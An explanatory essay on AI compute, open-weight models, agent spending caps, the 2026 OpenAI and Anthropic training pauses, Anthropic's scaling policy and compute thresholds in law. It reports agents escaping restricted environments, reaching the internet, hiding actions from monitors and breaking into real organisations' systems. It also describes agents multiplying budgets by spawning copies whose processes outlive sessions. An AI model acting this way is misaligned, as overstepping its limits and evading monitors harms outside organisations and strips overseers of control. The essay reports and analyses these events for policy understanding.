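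The right to take chips back gives an owner the most influence during a shortage, when the renter can't easily replace them. When chips are plentiful, the owner has more to lose if the renter leaves. Anthropic reduces its dependence on SpaceX by also renting from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, though they too compete with Anthropic. It has more control over the chips it leases directly, in data centres that other companies operate for it, than it would under an ordinary cloud contract.

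### The spread of open-weight models

Open-weight models spread capability more widely. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models without permission. They trail the best closed models by only about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed 13% of the text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. Customers therefore paid Anthropic at least about twice as much as they paid for the same amount of text from open models. They seem to use open models for much of their routine work and pay extra when they think a better model is worth it. One platform can't represent the whole market, but these figures suggest that a lead of a few months is still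 valuable.

A four-month lag is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap is 5 points. If the leaders improved twice as fast, it would be 10 points.

The lag may also be longer than comparisons of public models suggest. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies have more powerful unreleased models. If a developer used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matched it four months after release, the developer would have had a seven-month lead. During those months, it could use the stronger model to help build the next one.

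People who download a model's published parameters still need chips to run it. In the earlier example, each H100 could run about two copies, after accounting for time spent waiting for memory. Someone who rented eight chips could run about 16 copies of an equally good open model, while a company with a million chips could run about 2 million. The larger fleet would have the advantage in work that many copies can do in parallel, such as testing thousands of research ideas.

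Some uses require only one copy of a model. A person who wants to break into a particular computer network, for example, may need only a capable model and a modest budget. Open-weight models therefore give that kind of power to many more people, even if a few companies own most of the chips. These models do more to give others a capability than to help them do as much work with it as the leading companies can.

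### What computing power can't supply

An agent that can design a good medical study still needs access to patient records, and one that can manage investments needs an account with money in it. Running more copies of the agent doesn't provide either. Agents can sometimes break in, as the Hugging Face attack showed, but the victim can respond by fixing the security flaw or blocking their access.

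SpaceX's attempt to become a large cloud provider shows why trust matters. Fortune quotes a sceptic who says governments and big companies choose data centres partly for their location and for what happens if something fails. One enormous site in Memphis doesn't provide the worldwide network or legal arrangements that Amazon has built. Anthropic says customers in finance, health care and government increasingly need their computing done within their own region to meet legal requirements.

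Physical work sets another limit. Suppose a power station takes one year to design and four years to approve and build. A million copies of an excellent engineer might finish the design in a day, but the station would still take four years to approve and build. Musk told investors in October that power, cooling and electrical equipment were limiting how fast SpaceX could add computing capacity, as IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports. Robots could eventually do more of the construction, but someone would have to build them first.

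Legal authority can stop equipment that is already running. In July 2026 a lawsuit asked a court to order SpaceX to shut down gas turbines that powered Colossus 2 because they lacked the required permits. TMTPost's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* warned that this could put part of the Anthropic contract at risk.

A company with a lot of compute can earn money and use it to buy equipment, hire people with the right permissions or lobby for different laws. A lack of equipment, permissions or favorable laws therefore slows the company in turning computing power into other kinds of power more than it prevents it from doing so. An AI system acting without its owner's approval would find this harder, because it has no legal right to own property or sign contracts and would need either willing helpers or people it could deceive.

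Legal authority also determines who inside a company controls its compute. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that its founders will largely control the company through a special class of shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern Anthropic, would take over once enough founders had left. Until then, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

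## Limits that people set on purpose

Chip shortages, missing permits and distrust slow AI down without anyone intending it, but people also set limits deliberately. A user can cap what one system spends, a company can stop a training run, and a government can regulate every large run in its territory. Those who lose something because of a limit usually have a reason to loosen it.

### Caps on a single system

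A developer who runs an agent can cap its tokens, its running time or the money it spends. Some caps, like Anthropic's task budgets, are only advice to the model. Others are enforced by separate software that stops the agent when it reaches the cap. A length penalty in training changes how much compute a model tends to use without setting a cap.

A cap on each agent achieves little if the agent can start others. Suppose an agent may use 100,000 tokens and launch ten copies of itself, each with the same allowance and permission. After three rounds there are 1,111 agents with a total of 111 million tokens. Developers can prevent this by making all the copies share one budget, or by denying the agent permission to start new processes, which are programs that run alongside it. Ending an agent's session doesn't always stop the processes it started.

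A spending cap that is too low can waste the user's money. If a job costs $12 and the agent stops at $10, the user has spent $10 and may have nothing usable. This happens more often as tasks get longer, because a cap that suits hour-long jobs would stop most day-long ones.

People loosen permission requirements for a similar reason. An agent that asks for approval every five minutes interrupts its user 96 times in an eight-hour day. A user who has approved the first 50 requests will probably approve the rest without reading them, or turn the requests off. Raising a cap is often sensible because longer tasks tend to be worth more, but it also makes the worst case worse. If a company lets 1,000 agents spend $500 each instead of $10, the most that a shared fault could waste rises from $10,000 to $500,000.

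Software flaws can let AI systems get past a limit that nobody has relaxed. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments where it trains and tests models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

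METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. Failures of such limits also affect outsiders, and OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

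### The pauses of 2026

In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment. For two weeks, the company stopped the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

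The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and also stopped running them internally with tools. It blocked internet access, fixed the flaws its agents had found, and resumed both 11 days later. In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

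Anthropic's interruptions were narrower. At the end of August, it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Some of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

Pauses this short delay progress very little. If capability rises 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an 11-day pause loses less than half a point, even if all progress stops. That is a small part of the best closed models' lead over open-weight ones. The financial cost is larger but bearable. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $1.5 billion in 11 days, and the chips that served its customers kept bringing in revenue. The 2026 pauses therefore provide no evidence about whether a company would accept a delay long enough to lose its lead.

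### Can one company afford to stop?

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

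The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

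The policy still contains promises to delay "highly capable" models, but those promises depend on competitors. Anthropic's working test for such a model is whether it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
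- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close competitor with weak safeguards, which is the case Anthropic's argument is about. Version 3.4, which Anthropic issued in July 2026, still has the appendix on competitors.

These conditions could soon matter, because METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has about doubled in speed. But Anthropic would need good evidence about its rivals' unreleased models, and it admits in the policy that it often won't know which case applies.

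Anthropic raised the same worry in its prospectus, warning investors that rivals without such safeguards might improve their models faster, Yeni Şafak reports. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A six-month halt would therefore leave it with no models as new as those that now bring in most of its revenue.

The usual reply is that incidents are expensive too, which the prospectus also supports. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that Anthropic could also face lawsuits over harm its models cause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*,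 quotes a warning that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic incident.

But a careful company pays for the whole delay and gets only part of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious incident costs a company $40 billion if its own AI causes it and $20 billion if a rival's does. Slowing down costs the company $2.5 billion and makes its AI five percentage points less likely to cause an incident. On average, this saves the company $2 billion and its rival $1 billion. The two together would gain from the delay, but the company that slowed down would lose $500 million.

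That calculation leaves out people outside the industry. A company can't lose more than it owns, so in a large enough disaster the victims would bear most of the loss. Incidents give companies a reason to be careful, as OpenAI's pauses suggest, but a weaker reason than the public has. OpenAI also paused only after something had gone wrong, and for about as long as the repairs took.

### Compute thresholds in law

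A law can remove the disadvantage of acting alone, at least among the companies it covers. GovAI notes that company policies like Anthropic's were a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three laws use training compute to determine which models get special attention.

European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California set its threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Developers of models above that threshold must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish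 a safety framework. New York uses the same compute threshold in a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

None of these laws caps compute. Grok 4 used an estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is 50 times the European threshold and five times the American ones, and its developer could legally have used ten times as much if it met the duties. Those duties cost little compared with training. Fifty compliance staff at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, while OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on final training runs in 2024.

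Lawmakers chose compute as the measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, from the number of chips and the length of the run. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. But compute is only a stand-in for capability, and the relation between them keeps changing.

### How better algorithms erode a threshold

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today takes

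$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}$$

two years later. A model that would have needed a safety report in California could then be trained with a ninth of the compute that triggers one. About a month after that, it would slip below the European threshold too. The speed of this erosion depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) | Time to fall from $10^{26}$ to $10^{25}$ |
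|---|---|---|
| 1.6×, Gundlach's estimate with model size and data fixed | $3.9 \times 10^{25}$ | 4.9 years |
| 3×, the usual estimate for pre-training | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 2.1 years |
| 10×, Epoch AI's estimate for all training | $10^{24}$ | 1 year |
| 20×, MIRI's forecast for catching up | $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 9 months |

The last row is the least certain, but it may be the most relevant to a law because it concerns how cheaply a follower can reproduce what a leader has already done.

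As a training-compute threshold erodes, companies a year or two behind the leading developers can reach the capabilities that worried lawmakers without triggering the same duties. The leading developers remain covered because their training runs keep growing. Inference compute opens another gap, because a user can let a model below the threshold work much longer on a problem, and none of that work counts as training.

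The European Commission can change its threshold, and a California agency must recommend updates to the legal definitions every year. But to keep up with threefold annual progress, a threshold would have to fall by two thirds each year. The European threshold would reach about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP after two years, and more small companies and research groups would have to pay for testing and paperwork.

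Another option is to set the threshold in effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms. Anthropic did this in its October 2024 policy, which called for a full assessment after every fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. With training compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute rises fourfold in about seven months. A company can use this kind of threshold if it can measure its own methods, but a regulator would find it harder because outside estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from about 2× to 60×. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic instead recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

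### Slowing everyone at once

Some people want a hard cap on training compute. In 2025 researchers at MIRI drafted an international agreement that would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which European duties begin. Countries would move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored sites. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because they would weaken a cap on compute alone, just as they weaken a reporting threshold. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after about four years a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP could achieve what takes $10^{26}$ now.

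The wait would be longer if many algorithmic gains appear only as training runs grow, as Gundlach and colleagues found, because a cap would stop the runs from growing. With gains of 1.6× a year, the same erosion would take almost ten years. This is one of the better arguments that a cap could work for long enough to matter, though it rests on the small experiments described earlier.

So few companies make advanced chips and their memory that inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Finding the millions already installed would be harder, and a developer could spread a forbidden training run over several sites. Limits would also delay any benefits that better systems could bring to patients and businesses, and countries that obeyed them would fall behind any that cheated.

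Dario Amodei proposed milder measures in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, developers to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate internationally. According to Boston 25 News, he also warned that month that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet.

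Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, but Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone. Developers might want to agree to slow down together, as in the example of two developers who would both profit from spending less. But competition law often forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, so they would probably need a government's approval.

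The American government has mostly opposed such limits. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. He rejected new guardrails after Amodei's essay, and the Associated Press reported at the end of September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Trump's administration has also punished a company for setting its own limit. Nolan describes how Anthropic refused to allow every lawful government use of its models, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full court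 to rehear the case. The dispute is about how customers use models, not about compute, but it gives other developers a reason to hesitate before setting limits the government dislikes.

American opposition to a cap matters more than any other country's would, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Other governments could regulate the compute located in their countries, but an international cap without US participation would miss most of the training runs it was meant to stop.
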